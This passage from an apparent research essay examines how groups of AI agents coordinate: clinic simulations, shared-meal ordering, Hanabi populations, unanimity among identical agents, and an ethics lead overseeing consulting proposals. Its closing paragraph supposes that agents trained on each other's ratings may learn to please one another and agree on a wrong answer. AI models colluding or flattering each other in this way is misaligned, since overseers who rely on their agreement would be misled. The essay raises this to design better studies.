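More communication didn't always help. At a simulated clinic with shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams successfully handled 81.0 percent of urgent cases when agents couldn't message one another and 69.5 percent when they could. Clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the messaging teams' rate to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. When agents arranged shared meals and trips, they often placed the order before reading messages about what someone needed. Blocking the order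 until the agent had read its messages made 73 percent of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 46 percent when the researchers reran them without the block.

Both studies put already trained models into groups and did not train them on feedback from one another, so we can't tell from the failures whether such training would make agents better or worse at working together.

### What makes a group worth learning from

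Varied partners help if their habits really differ. Hu and colleagues also tried training a whole population of Hanabi agents together, but this did not make them good partners for unfamiliar agents. A population can settle on private conventions just as a pair can, which is why other-play breaks them. Copies of one model may provide even less variety. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents tended to choose the same option when they received the same information. In one test where they saw a shared record of success, they chose unanimously in all 24 runs. Approval from ten such agents could therefore be little more informative than approval from one.

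The evidence for independent judges is promising but less direct. Srinivasan and colleagues had teams of AI agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and added an ethics lead with authority over the team but outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap, adding the lead raised the proposals' ethics scores above the single agent's. But the lead ran on the same model as the rest of the team, and another Claude model scored the proposals. So although the lead was independent of the team's division of labour, it might have shared blind spots with both the team and the scorer.

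The evidence is strongest for contact with facts outside the group. The grid-world learner kept its own skill by practising without experts, and sepsis teams did better when someone ran the program on patient records. Agents choosing between Q and M had nothing outside the game to check, so either letter was as good as the other. People can also provide this contact, since a patient or customer may have information that none of the agents has, but only if the agents read the person's message before they act.

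To test peer feedback directly, researchers could train some agents on ratings from fixed partners and others on ratings from a changing mix of people and different models, then evaluate both groups with unfamiliar partners, as Melting Pot does. The tasks should have results that researchers can check independently, because agents that have learned to please one another may agree on a wrong answer.
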